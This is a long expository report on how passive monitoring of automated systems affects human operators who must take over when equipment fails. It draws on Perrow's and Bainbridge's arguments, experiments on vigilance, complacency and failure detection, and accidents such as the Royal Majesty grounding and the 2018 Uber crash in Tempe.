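# Passive monitoring and the disorientation of operators who must take over when equipment fails

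## Perrow's argument about operators who only watch

Passive monitoring means watching an automatic system that needs no action for long periods. Airline pilots do it in cruise, as do control-room operators in power stations and chemical plants, and officers on ships that steer themselves. The job exists because the equipment may fail, and someone must then take over. Psychologists, engineers and sociologists have long argued over whether the watching itself makes people worse at taking over. In a 1982 report for the US Navy, the American sociologist Charles Perrow made an early case that it does.

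The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 is an example. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on an autopilot that took its position from a satellite receiver. Soon after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current, and the autopilot kept steering by that estimate. The receiver's only warnings were a brief chirp and a few small letters on its display. For more than thirty hours, the officers watched a ship that seemed to be on course. It ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was.

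The accident board faulted the officers for missing the problem "despite repeated indications". In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) contrast that verdict with earlier research showing that people monitor automation poorly, rely on warning systems instead of checking manually, and come to trust a machine that has been reliable.

In this report, handover means the transfer of control, or of a decision, from an automatic system to a person. A takeover request is a signal that calls on the person to resume control, such as the tone that sounds when an autopilot disconnects. A silent failure is one that the system does not signal, so the person must notice it unaided. The failure on the *Royal Majesty* was very nearly silent, so the officers had no takeover request to mark when their work began and first had to discover that there was anything to take over.

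### The 1982 report

Perrow studied organisations, and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 led him to study accidents, the subject of his best-known book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). Before the book, he prepared a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the President's Commission that investigated it, and published an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). Perrow (1982) made the argument about operators who only watch in *Organizational Context of Human Factors*, written for the Office of Naval Research, and a version followed in the journal *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1983.

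Perrow was writing for human factors engineers, who fit machines to the reach, sight, memory and capacity for work of the people who use them. He thought this work was more urgent than anything he had to add, but he complained that it treated one person in front of one machine as the whole problem and left out the organisation that buys the machine and employs the person.

Perrow argued that new materials and electronics had let buyers ask for more speed, power and capacity, and that the resulting equipment made some of the operators' work tedious and some of it frantic. In the tedious jobs, an operator scans a screen for a submarine's track among the static or watches nuclear plant dials that hardly move. These jobs need less skill than the ones they replaced, and the people in them understand little of the system as a whole. In the frantic jobs, operators deal with faster aircraft and busier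 shipping lanes, and have to keep hundreds of possible configurations in mind, spot a wrong reading quickly and work out what it means. Overloaded operators drop some of their tasks, and Perrow feared this could lead to disaster.

Perrow described some jobs as "long periods of inaction with short bursts of action". He quoted Earl Wiener, who had written about crews that flew airliners into the ground while still in control of them. Wiener predicted that the pressing question would soon be how little work a person can do safely. Perrow added that organisational theory had yet to produce any sensible design for such jobs.

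One of Perrow's examples is the head-up display, which projects a picture of the runway or carrier deck onto a clear sheet in front of the pilot, who lines the picture up with the real thing. The display makes landing easier, but it also wears down the skill that the pilot's life will depend on if the display fails. Perrow reported that some military pilots were enthusiastic about these displays and others refused to use them.

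Towards the end of the report a table matches kinds of design with the work they produce. For operators who monitor machines, Perrow listed four effects:

- loss of the skills needed to intervene and to handle a crisis
- inattention
- hesitancy to intervene
- overconfidence in the hardware

The next row reverses the roles, with a computer monitoring the performance of a person who is doing the work. In this case he expected the person's skill, attention and readiness to hold up, along with their understanding of the system and ability to detect faults. Together, the two rows compare how the same person would meet the same failure after two different kinds of shift.

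Perrow took most of the list from other people. He said human factors engineers already recognised the loss of skill. Aviation researchers' concern about inattention had prompted special studies, including one by the scheme that collects confidential incident reports from pilots. He took the charge of overconfidence from writing about ships. He cited nothing for hesitancy, and he ran no experiments on any of the four.

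### The argument in steps

Perrow never numbered his argument. Put in causal order, with the links that he left implicit filled in, it runs as follows.

1. Automatic equipment takes over the routine work, and the operator's job shrinks to watching it.
2. Long watching with nothing to do breeds inattention and overconfidence in the hardware, so the operator notices a failure late or misses it.
3. An operator who has not been making the adjustments has a poor grasp of the system, and when it fails does not know what state it is in.
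4. The skills of intervening and of handling a crisis have weakened for want of use.
5. The failure turns too little work into too much within moments. Short of time, and faced with readings that do not fit together, the operator hesitates or acts on a mistaken idea of what is going on.

The first step of Perrow's argument is about how people design work, and the rest is about how that work affects the operator. Late noticing, a poor grasp of the system's state and lost skill can each occur without the others. A loud alarm would fix late noticing but would not improve the operator's understanding of the plant. A pilot who flies by hand every week may keep the skill and still miss a silent failure. Perrow could therefore be right about one of these effects and wrong about another, and a finding that operators who only watch notice failures late is not evidence that they have lost skill.

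An accident alone cannot settle Perrow's argument, because there is no comparison case. Nobody knows whether the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have done better if they had plotted the ship's position by hand all the way from Bermuda. Perrow also did not say how long operators must monitor, or how rare failures must be, before the harm sets in.

### Why organisations build the job

Perrow thought his own discipline could help explain why engineers keep designing jobs that consist of watching, if watching is so bad for operators. His answer starts with who suffers from a bad design. The engineer will probably never learn how the equipment worked out. Senior managers hear little about any trouble, perhaps only after they have awarded the next contract. The operators live with it every day, but everyone else discounts their complaints as self-serving. In the Navy, equipment took years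 to arrive, while officers in design and procurement changed posts every two or three years.

Under those conditions, engineers follow what Perrow called a design logic. They favour equipment that is new, compact and cheap to build, with standard gauges and separate information about each subsystem. Operators would rather have proven equipment that is easy to maintain, controls they can tell apart, and several ways of checking what the whole system is doing. When a panel shows each subsystem separately, operators have to work out the state of the whole system themselves, which is hard when they have had no reason to think about it for hours.

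Perrow's worst example was a high-pressure steam plant that the Navy designed, he said, with human factors engineers "nowhere in sight" and then put into about 100 ships. Six people spread across several decks ran each plant, using hundreds of gauges and communicating by loudspeaker. The plants had 37 serious boiler explosions in five years. The case is good evidence that the Navy neglected its operators, but we can learn little from it about passive monitoring, because the crew had far too much to do.

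Operators fared better where they had some power. In aviation, the pilots' union had the money to contest a finding of pilot error, and a manufacturer also suffers when a badly designed cargo door blows open in flight. Boeing had human factors specialists working on the flight decks of its 757 and 767 from the beginning. But Perrow heard of a specialist there who warned that the knobs on a navigation radio were too stiff. The designers gave way only after he had measured the force needed to turn the equivalent knobs on three earlier Boeing aircraft. By then the company had ordered the equipment, making it a mistake of about half a million dollars.

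*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) retells the writer Tom Wolfe's story of the first American space flights, in which the astronaut was little more than a test subject. He could work some thrusters and press an abort button that the designers could just as well have automated. The public treated the astronauts as heroes, and on Wolfe's account this won them a share in the flying. If he was right, the amount of control left to the operator depended on public standing as well as on engineering.

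Most operators have no such standing, and Perrow thought that managers and engineers then design discretion out of their work. In his account, they see the operator as a stand-in for a robot that nobody has built yet, and they base the layout, incentives and punishments on that view. Operators resist, and their resistance seems to prove that they were unreliable all along. He also mentioned a harsher explanation, from the Marxist literature on work and a study of the machine-tool industry, that managers will give up some efficiency to control their workers. His own, milder position was that technical requirements do not fully determine a design, so designers make choices, usually without realizing it.

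Organizations also tend to choose passive monitoring after equipment fails. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip made the North American air defence command, NORAD, send false reports of missile launches to other command posts. Its staff had no screens showing what the equipment was sending, so NORAD installed some. Perrow remarked in the book that three new shifts of enlisted men and women were presumably now watching them.

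When a failure ends in an accident, investigators and managers tend to call it operator error. Perrow thought they often chose that label either by elimination, because no equipment had broken, or because it was politically convenient to assume that a sophisticated design could not be at fault. He preferred the tennis term "forced errors." Two months after Three Mile Island, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, told the press that the real cause was the operators' failure to follow procedure. Perrow disputed this at length in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. The operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because they feared overfilling the vessel that regulates the reactor's pressure. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had done the same in 1977. One of Babcock and Wilcox's engineers then wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with the same equipment,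 but it did so only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Perrow went further in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry from after 1999, and said that the operators' training had taught them to cut back. The manufacturer's training department had maintained that operators learned not to cut back when the reactor was losing coolant. Both statements could be true, because the operators did not know that the reactor was losing coolant.

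Blaming an accident on operator error also leads to calls for better training or fewer operators, while the job itself stays the same. Perrow's 1982 report gives an example from American shipping. When navigation and collision-avoidance aids failed to reduce accidents, the industry responded with more automation, and ships' officers spent more of their time monitoring it. The last of the numbered steps thus leads back to the first. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote about airline cockpits, was similarly suspicious of piecemeal repairs. He thought that a new warning signal or a round of retraining was too often a sign of poor overall design.

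Perrow acknowledged that most of his account of the pressures on design engineers was conjecture, and that he knew of no systematic evidence or even good case studies. He gave a stronger warning about his discussion of how equipment shapes operators and organisations, which includes the four effects of monitoring. He wrote that it "cannot be documented" and rested on speculations that urgently needed empirical investigation. He also concentrated on systems whose designers seemed to have neglected operators, and made no claim about other systems.

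The encyclopedia entry includes Perrow's complaint that investigators blame conditions A and B when they find them at the scene of an accident, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident. The same objection applies to his own argument. Smooth takeovers by operators who had only been watching seldom lead to a commission of inquiry, so even a large collection of accidents cannot show how often watching leads to a bad takeover.

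### Complexity, coupling and disorientation

In the same years Perrow was developing a general theory of accidents, which traces operators' confusion to another source, the system itself. The theory concerns systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. An assembly line is not, because a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one at the end. A system is tightly coupled when its processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can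 teach an absent lecturer's class. Perrow held that in a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the safeguards. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the system's structure.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes operators who are, in effect, disoriented. The interactions are "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", partly because operators cannot see them and partly because, even when they can, they do not believe them. The 1981 article adds that operators in this position usually assume that something else is happening, something they understand, and act on that assumption. Complexity makes the system's state harder to know, and tight coupling leaves operators less time to work it out.

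But operators can become disoriented without having been idle. At Three Mile Island a relief valve had stuck open, and the control room showed the command the automatic system had sent to the valve but did not directly show the valve's position. The manufacturer's experts at the site also found the event mysterious. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived saw what the operators had missed and, by Perrow's account, saved the rest of the core. If the confusion had come simply from not having been in control of the plant, the newcomer should have been the most confused person in the room. One case proves little, and the operators may have been slower because they had spent quiet nights watching steady dials. Still, the accident that started Perrow's work on the subject supports his theory of complex systems much better than his argument about operators who only watch.

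Perrow also retells the 1967 wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, in which a handover went wrong even though the controls were simple. The captain was taking his tanker through the Scilly Islands at full speed, a route that saved about six hours, because missing the tide at his destination could have set him back five days. Fishing boats delayed his last turn. When he ordered the wheel hard left, nothing happened, because he had left the steering on automatic after last using it himself. He threw the switch and helped the helmsman turn the wheel, but it was too late, and 100,000 tons of oil went into the sea. Perrow treats the case mainly as one of economic pressure, but it also shows an experienced captain who was busy and did not know the state of the system.

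If passive watching disorients operators, then someone who has watched a simple machine for hours should be slow and confused when it fails. If complexity disorients them, a busy operator in a complex plant should be confused too, and giving that operator more to do beforehand will not help much. Perrow did not separate these two explanations, and he later conceded that his theory had developed the psychology of accidents less than the structure of systems.

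### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, reached much the same conclusion in a paper she presented at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982. Perrow did not cite it in his report, which is dated two months later. The central irony in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

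Her reasoning begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These usually include handling abnormal conditions. Automation therefore removes the easy part of the job and leaves the part that is hardest to do well to people who now get less practice at it.

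Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. When a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge asked on what basis they could do so if human judgement was inadequate to begin with. Unused skills also decay, and it takes time to build up a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge concluded that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do.

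The numbered steps fit Bainbridge's argument almost as well as Perrow's, but she explained the operator's trouble by attention, memory and skill, while he explained it by who bears the burden of a design and who gets the blame. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She used the story to ask what skill means to the people who have it, including the confidence that they can take over. Perrow could have told the same story to show management's wish for control.

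On Bainbridge's account, good intentions are not enough, because even a company that cared only about its operators would meet the central irony once it automated the easy part of their work. Perrow's account is more hopeful, since changing who is held responsible for bad designs should improve operators' jobs, as he thought it had to some extent in the airlines. Bainbridge's claims are much easier to test, because researchers can compare people controlling a process with people watching it in a laboratory, but cannot easily recreate a procurement office there. Both thought that some systems should not be built. Bainbridge wrote that this was true of any process that can fail within seconds, with unacceptable consequences, when no reliable automatic response is possible. Perrow suspected that blaming operator error helped people avoid concluding that a system should not be built.

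## Whether people who watch notice failures later than people who control

Perrow and Bainbridge both expected people who only watch a machine to be slow to notice when it fails. By 1982 psychologists had been studying lapses of attention on long watches for more than thirty years. A few engineers had also compared people controlling a system with people watching an autopilot control it. Their results only partly support this expectation, and one careful experiment with professional pilots suggests the opposite.

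### Long watches and rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they had been on watch, the more often they missed blips on the screen, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate the problem.

Mackworth built a device he called the Clock Test. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one equal step each second, and occasionally skipped a step. The observer had to report the skips. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, and some observers kept watch for two hours.

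People get worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews and similar teams, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Researchers have since found the decrement in many tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection falls from about 85 percent to 75 percent, and in the others from around 70 percent to just over 50 percent.

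Mackworth also tried to keep his observers alert. A half-hour break restored their performance completely. In another condition, having to listen for a telephone while they watched made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. He told a further group to expect more signals while a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, but this made no difference. Evidently people can miss a signal even when they know that it matters and roughly when to expect it.

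Psychologists disagree about what declines. An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from the background, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every glance at the display yields some amount of evidence, which varies from moment to moment but is higher on average when there is a signal. The observer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread around them:

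d′ = (average with a signal − average without one) / standard deviation

The criterion is the amount of evidence an observer needs before reporting something. Raising it lowers both correct detections and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity makes the observer worse at telling signals from non-signals. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that a long watch raises the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that it reduces sensitivity. The pace of the task may explain some of the conflict, since sensitivity seems to fall mainly when events come quickly. But observers may also stop attending for a while because they look away, doze or daydream. They then report nothing, which can look in the statistics like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher criterion. This is a serious possibility, according to the Dalhousie review.

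The difference matters for control room design because a loud alarm will get the attention of an operator who is daydreaming, but may help less when the operator has seen something odd and is waiting to be sure. Such waiting resembles the hesitancy on Perrow's list. It can be reasonable, because observers learn from experience how rare real signals are.

However, the clock is a poor model of most control rooms. Its pointer skipped 36 times an hour, while an autopilot may run for months without a fault. Each skip also lasted only a moment, so an observer could miss it through a single lapse of attention. By contrast, the small letters on the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver stayed on the display for 34 hours, and anyone who looked carefully once would have noticed them. All of Mackworth's observers were watching, so his results cannot show whether people in control would have done better.

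### Complacency

People may also miss a failure because they have stopped looking for one. Complacency means checking an automatic system less often than its actual reliability warrants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance.

Forty people each completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially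 fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one.

Gawron (2019) gives detection rates from a 1996 study by Parasuraman and colleagues in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection. Participants did tracking and fuel management by hand. When they were also responsible for the engine readings, they detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions. When an automatic system handled the readings and they only monitored it, they detected fewer than 40 percent. Pilots did better as monitors but still detected fewer than 60 percent.

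This large gap between watching and doing appeared when participants had two other tasks and neglected the automated one, so idleness did not cause it. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people only the monitoring task, the participants detected malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Perrow had grouped inattention and overconfidence together as effects of monitoring, but the evidence ties the vigilance decrement to long, monotonous watches and complacency to busy people. Giving an operator more to do could therefore cure the vigilance decrement but cause complacency.

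A low detection rate does not prove complacency either, a word Parasuraman and colleagues put in quotation marks in their paper's title. Someone who rarely checks a nearly perfect machine because something else is more urgent may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss some of its failures. To show that people check too little, a researcher has to record how often they look and work out how often they should.

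### Tracking a target, or watching an autopilot do it

The simplest test of Perrow's claim is to compare how quickly people controlling a system and people watching it notice the same failure. In 1969 Laurence Young asked people to detect sudden changes in how a display responded to its controls. People watching someone else's tracking took two to five times as long as people doing the tracking.

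The best-known experiment of this kind is by Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, which they published in a journal in 1979. The task was to keep a cursor on a target that wandered around a small screen. A joystick moved the cursor, in a way that mixed two kinds of control. With speed control, pushing the stick sets how fast the cursor moves. With acceleration control, it sets how quickly that speed changes, so the cursor is slow to get going and hard to stop. One number, a, fixed the mixture:

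response = (1 − a) × speed control + a × acceleration control

Normally a was 0.3. In a failure it jumped to 0.9 without any signal, and the cursor became sluggish and tended to overshoot.

The participants were five male students on a flight-training course. Each of them both controlled the cursor himself and watched a simulated autopilot control it. Wickens and Kessel had adjusted the autopilot's delay so that it tracked about as well as a person. Each trial lasted 150 seconds. Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed a failure, and the system returned to normal if they had not done so within six seconds.

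All five participants detected failures faster when they were in control. Wickens and Kessel described them as only slightly less accurate in that role, using a measure that allows for false alarms. But with no other task to do, they caught on average about 48 percent of the failures as controllers and 69 percent as watchers, with similar rates of false alarms. The detection times also cover only the failures that people caught, and because the controllers missed so many, the ones they caught may have been easier. Wickens and Kessel said that the main change looked like a shift in bias, with watchers taking longer and being somewhat more accurate. Taken alone, the experiment supports the view that control makes people detect failures faster, but not that it makes them miss fewer.

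They also gave participants a second tracking task for the other hand, to see whether a heavier workload would eliminate the controllers' advantage. The extra task slowed detection by about the same amount in both roles. Wickens and Kessel (1977) had presented an earlier version of the experiment, with only three people, at a conference under the same title. In that version, the advantage grew with the workload. Both samples are too small to put much weight on either result.

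### What the hand can feel

Wickens and Kessel thought controllers noticed failures faster because of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. When the cursor turns sluggish, a person trying to keep it on target starts making quicker, larger corrections. Controllers can therefore feel the change in their hand movements as well as see it on the screen, while watchers can only see it.

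Their recordings fit this account reasonably well. After a failure, controllers' hand movements sped up before they pressed the trigger, and faster movements were modestly correlated with faster detection. Controllers' detections also came rapidly in the first second or so after the failure and then more slowly, while watchers' detections came at a steadier rate. Wickens and Kessel attributed the early burst to information from the hand, which faded as the person adjusted to the new way of moving.

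They had also considered another explanation. To detect a failure, an operator needs an idea of how the system normally behaves, which psychologists call an internal model. A controller can learn how the cursor responds to a given push, and should end up with a more precise model than someone who has only seen it move. But the experiment did not test this well, because the five students had taken both roles and could use in either one what they had learned in the other.

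The next experiment kept the roles apart. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, used eighteen people, whom they divided into three groups. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then watched the autopilot for three. Another watched first and then controlled, and a third watched throughout. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, an earlier account of the experiment, combined speed and accuracy into one score:

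score = 10 × accuracy − detection time in seconds

Accuracy scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. This time controllers were both faster and more accurate than watchers, and the difference in scores was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. Watchers did about as well as before, so the difference grew because controllers did better. Kessel and Wickens suggested that the five students who alternated between roles had carried the visual habits of watching into controlling the cursor, and had paid too little attention to their hands.

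People who had controlled the cursor for three days also became better watchers than people who had never controlled it. Familiarity with the laboratory cannot easily explain this, because people who watched for all six days did not improve between the first three days and the last three. People who had watched first had a small advantage on their first day as controllers, but it was not statistically reliable and was gone by the second day.

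Some of the disadvantage of watching may therefore come from never having done the job. Operators who have only supervised a process lack the experience of an airline captain who learned to fly by hand, and they will become more common as automation spreads. However, Kessel and Wickens tested their participants the day after they stopped controlling, so the study does not show whether the benefit of having controlled would last through several years of watching.

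One result fits poorly with the explanation that people who control detect failures by feel. Gawron describes another test in which Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that resisted the hand with one that moved freely. They expected people to detect fewer failures with the free stick, but found no such effect. This counts against the importance of force more than against proprioception as a whole, because a person can still feel their hand moving when nothing pushes back.

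### Pilots who did better by watching

In 1977 Ephrath and Curry published an experiment that got the opposite result. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated jet with no visibility. In some runs the autopilot flew the whole approach, in some the pilot did, and in others they shared control. For example, the pilot might steer left and right while the autopilot controlled the descent. Ephrath and Curry varied the wind and introduced failures that gradually took the aircraft off its path in one direction or the other.

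Pilots detected a failure sooner when the autopilot was flying the axis that had failed. They missed some failures on axes they were flying by hand, but none on axes they were only monitoring. The pilots were experienced, and the task was much closer to their real work than tracking a cursor.

Workload may explain part of the difference. Landing an aircraft by hand on instruments takes a good deal of attention, so the pilot has less to spare for spotting a fault. Ephrath had already reported the same pattern in 1975 and attributed it largely to the extra work of flying. But Ephrath and Curry found that detection times did not rise steadily with workload, as Gawron notes, and concluded that being in control had an influence of its own. If so, relieving the pilot of other duties would not remove the whole difference.

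### What could reconcile the results

Part of the answer may be that watching depends mainly on perception and thought, while controlling also depends on the capacity to make movements. In a 1980 experiment, Wickens and Kessel added either mental arithmetic or a second tracking task. The arithmetic made watchers worse at detecting failures, but the tracking task impaired only the controllers. Wickens and Kessel concluded that automation may shift the operator's workload without reducing it. If so, an airline crew reprogramming the computer while the autopilot flies would be poorly placed to notice failures, because reprogramming uses the same capacities as monitoring.

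In a 1981 survey, William Rouse conjectured that controlling helps people detect failures if it gives them cues to the failure and leaves them enough capacity to use those cues, and that otherwise it only adds to their work. Thomas Sheridan had similarly advised designers in 1976 to have people monitor when steering would take up their full attention and keep them from other displays with important information. Rouse's two conditions fit the experiments, since a tracking task on one small screen meets both and a blind landing probably does not.

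The kind of failure matters at least as much. In the tracking experiments, the controls began to behave differently, so the person had to move differently and could feel the change. In Ephrath's experiment, the aircraft drifted off its path. Pilots correct a drift with much the same movements as any other error, and Wickens and Kessel pointed out that pilots would therefore get little or no information about the failure from their hands.

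The type of failure also makes a large difference among people who are only watching. Gawron reports a 1968 simulator study in which autopilots failed during the final approach. In some runs the autopilot stopped responding, which for a while looks much like having nothing to correct, and pilots missed 39 of 216 such failures. In others it pushed the aircraft slowly off course, and they missed only 5 of 216. Without a warning light, the pilots took nearly 16 seconds on average to detect the unresponsive autopilot and about 7 to detect the slow drift.

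People in control can even miss a failure because they adapt to it quickly, which keeps the cursor or aircraft where it should be and the display looking normal. The remaining evidence is in their hand movements, and people tend to trust their eyes over their hands when the two conflict. In 1966 a researcher had already described people who adapted successfully to a change in the controls without noticing it.

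Ephrath and Young brought the opposing findings together in 1981, when controllers had noticed failures faster in simple tracking tasks and watchers had noticed them faster in a jet simulator. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues tested the question again with 20 airline and commercial pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot met two slowly developing problems, once when flying by hand and once with an autopilot. In one, the left engine lost its power over a minute. In the other, ice gradually made the elevator, the part of the tail that raises and lowers the nose, less effective.

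Pilots took about as long to detect the engine failure with the autopilot on (20.4 seconds on average) as when flying by hand (20.8 seconds). With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 first noticed the pressure drop on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, 13 first noticed that the aircraft was rolling and turning and needed correction. The feel of the aircraft helped pilots when they flew by hand, and having time to read the instruments helped them equally when the autopilot was on.

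No gauge showed the ice. Pilots noticed it after 70 seconds on average when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More worryingly, eight of the 20 pilots noticed nothing on autopilot until the aircraft began to stall. Two also noticed nothing until then when flying by hand, apparently because they had been correcting for the ice without realizing it.

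In this simulator the control column moved whenever the autopilot adjusted the aircraft. The 13 pilots who kept their hands on it while monitoring noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds earlier than the others. This gives some support to Wickens and Kessel's explanation, and suggests that people can benefit from feeling the controls move even when they are only monitoring. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, and those who held the column may have been more careful in other ways. Van den Eijkel and colleagues note that newer aircraft increasingly use electronic controls that do not move with the autopilot.

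None of these comparisons lasted long enough to test Perrow's claim in full. Wickens and Kessel's participants faced about two failures a minute. The pilots in the 2025 study flew for 8 to 12 minutes at a time and knew that the researchers wanted them to call out anything unusual. Someone who has watched a machine run without trouble for months, and has no reason to expect a fault today, might do much worse. Such a person is hard to study in an experiment, so the main evidence about long watches comes from accidents.

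### Silent failures at sea and on the road

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda at noon on 9 June 1995 and lost its satellite signal within the hour. Lützhöft and Dekker reconstruct how the error went unnoticed on the following evening:

- **19:20.** The chief officer identifies a radar echo as the first buoy of the shipping lane into Boston. It is a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west-south-west. Sun glare on the water keeps him from checking by eye.
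- **20:00.** The second officer takes over the watch, and with it the wrong position.
- **20:42.** A fishing boat tries to warn the ship by radio, calling only for a "cruise boat". The ship is by now 16.5 nautical miles from where its officers believe it to be.
- **About 21:20.** The second buoy fails to appear. The officer assumes that the radar has missed it, and tells the captain that he has seen it.
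- **22:20.** The ship veers. Five minutes earlier or less, a lookout has reported blue and white water, a sign of shallows.
- **22:25.** The ship runs aground.

Every hour during the voyage, the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart and compared it with the map on the radar screen. The two always agreed because both positions came from the same receiver. The autopilot was supposed to sound an alarm if the receiver's position differed from its own estimate, which it calculated from the compass and speed log. But the receiver was now estimating its position from the same instruments and labelling the results as valid satellite positions, so the two estimates matched.

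A second radio receiver, independent of the satellites, stood nearby, and several officers said they had looked at its display. But they did not plot its positions, and two sets of coordinates look similar until someone marks them on a chart. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that are available from data that a person can in practice observe. The warning letters on the satellite receiver were available but hard to observe, because they were about a sixth of the height of the position figures and appeared on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, where officers went only to read a position.

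The officers had learned from earlier, brief losses of signal that the map jumped about on the screen when the data went bad, so a steady map reassured them. They relied too much on one source, which fits the idea of complacency. Tiredness at the end of a long watch explains very little, since fresh officers took over during the voyage and made the same mistake. Steering by hand would not have helped either, because the ship answered its rudder normally and a helmsman following the same false positions would have felt nothing wrong. The officers needed to work out the position for themselves from an independent source.

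The death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 looks more like a plain failure to watch. A self-driving Uber test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path. It gave no warning until a fraction of a second before the crash. The operator had spent much of the trip looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber for doing too little about operator complacency. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one before the crash.

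Larger sets of accident reports can show which circumstances tend to occur together. Kaci and Sharma (2026), in *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, examined official reports on 30 groundings since 2012, when electronic charts began to become mandatory on ships. They identified 569 actions or omissions that affected a ship's safety. For each one, they recorded whether features such as fatigue, a lone watchkeeper or an ignored warning were present, and then looked for features that occurred together.

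They found two main patterns. In what they call passive navigation, one person is alone on watch, relies too much on the automatic systems, doesn't use all the available information and fails to make some decisions. In overloaded navigation, the crew are active but have too much to do. They communicate badly and correct the ship's course late, and junior officers may be reluctant to challenge senior ones. These patterns, both seen in recent accidents, are much like Perrow's division between tedious and frantic jobs. The difference between them suggests that a remedy for one might not help with the other, or might even make it worse.

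Kaci and Sharma go too far when they take the patterns as proof of what causes groundings. Some of their categories overlap almost by definition, since an officer who ignores the information in front of him will usually also omit a decision. The patterns also describe moments within accidents, and we cannot tell from them how many of the 30 ships went aground because someone was passive.

Perrow's complaint about accident investigations applies here too, since the study has no comparison group of voyages that ended safely. Suppose that 60 percent of groundings involved a lone officer relying on automation. That would be alarming if only 10 percent of ordinary night watches did, but it would mean very little if the share were 60 percent there too. The files also leave out officers who noticed a silent failure in time to prevent an accident.

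## Losing track of what the system is doing

When an alarm sounds, the operator knows that something has failed but may have little idea what state the system is in. Bainbridge explained this in terms of working storage, her name for the memory that people build up while they control a process. It holds mostly predictions and decisions that the operator has made and expects to need again, with few raw readings. For example, the operator may remember that a tank is filling faster than usual and will need attention before the next stage.

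This memory takes time to build. Bainbridge wrote that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. She expected people who had to take over suddenly from an automatic system to act on very little information, because they could not use wider knowledge of the plant's state until they had time to check and think.

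But operators who monitor passively are already in the room and have the same displays as operators who control the system. Bainbridge's argument therefore also depends on the claim that people learn less about a system by looking at its displays than by using them to make decisions.

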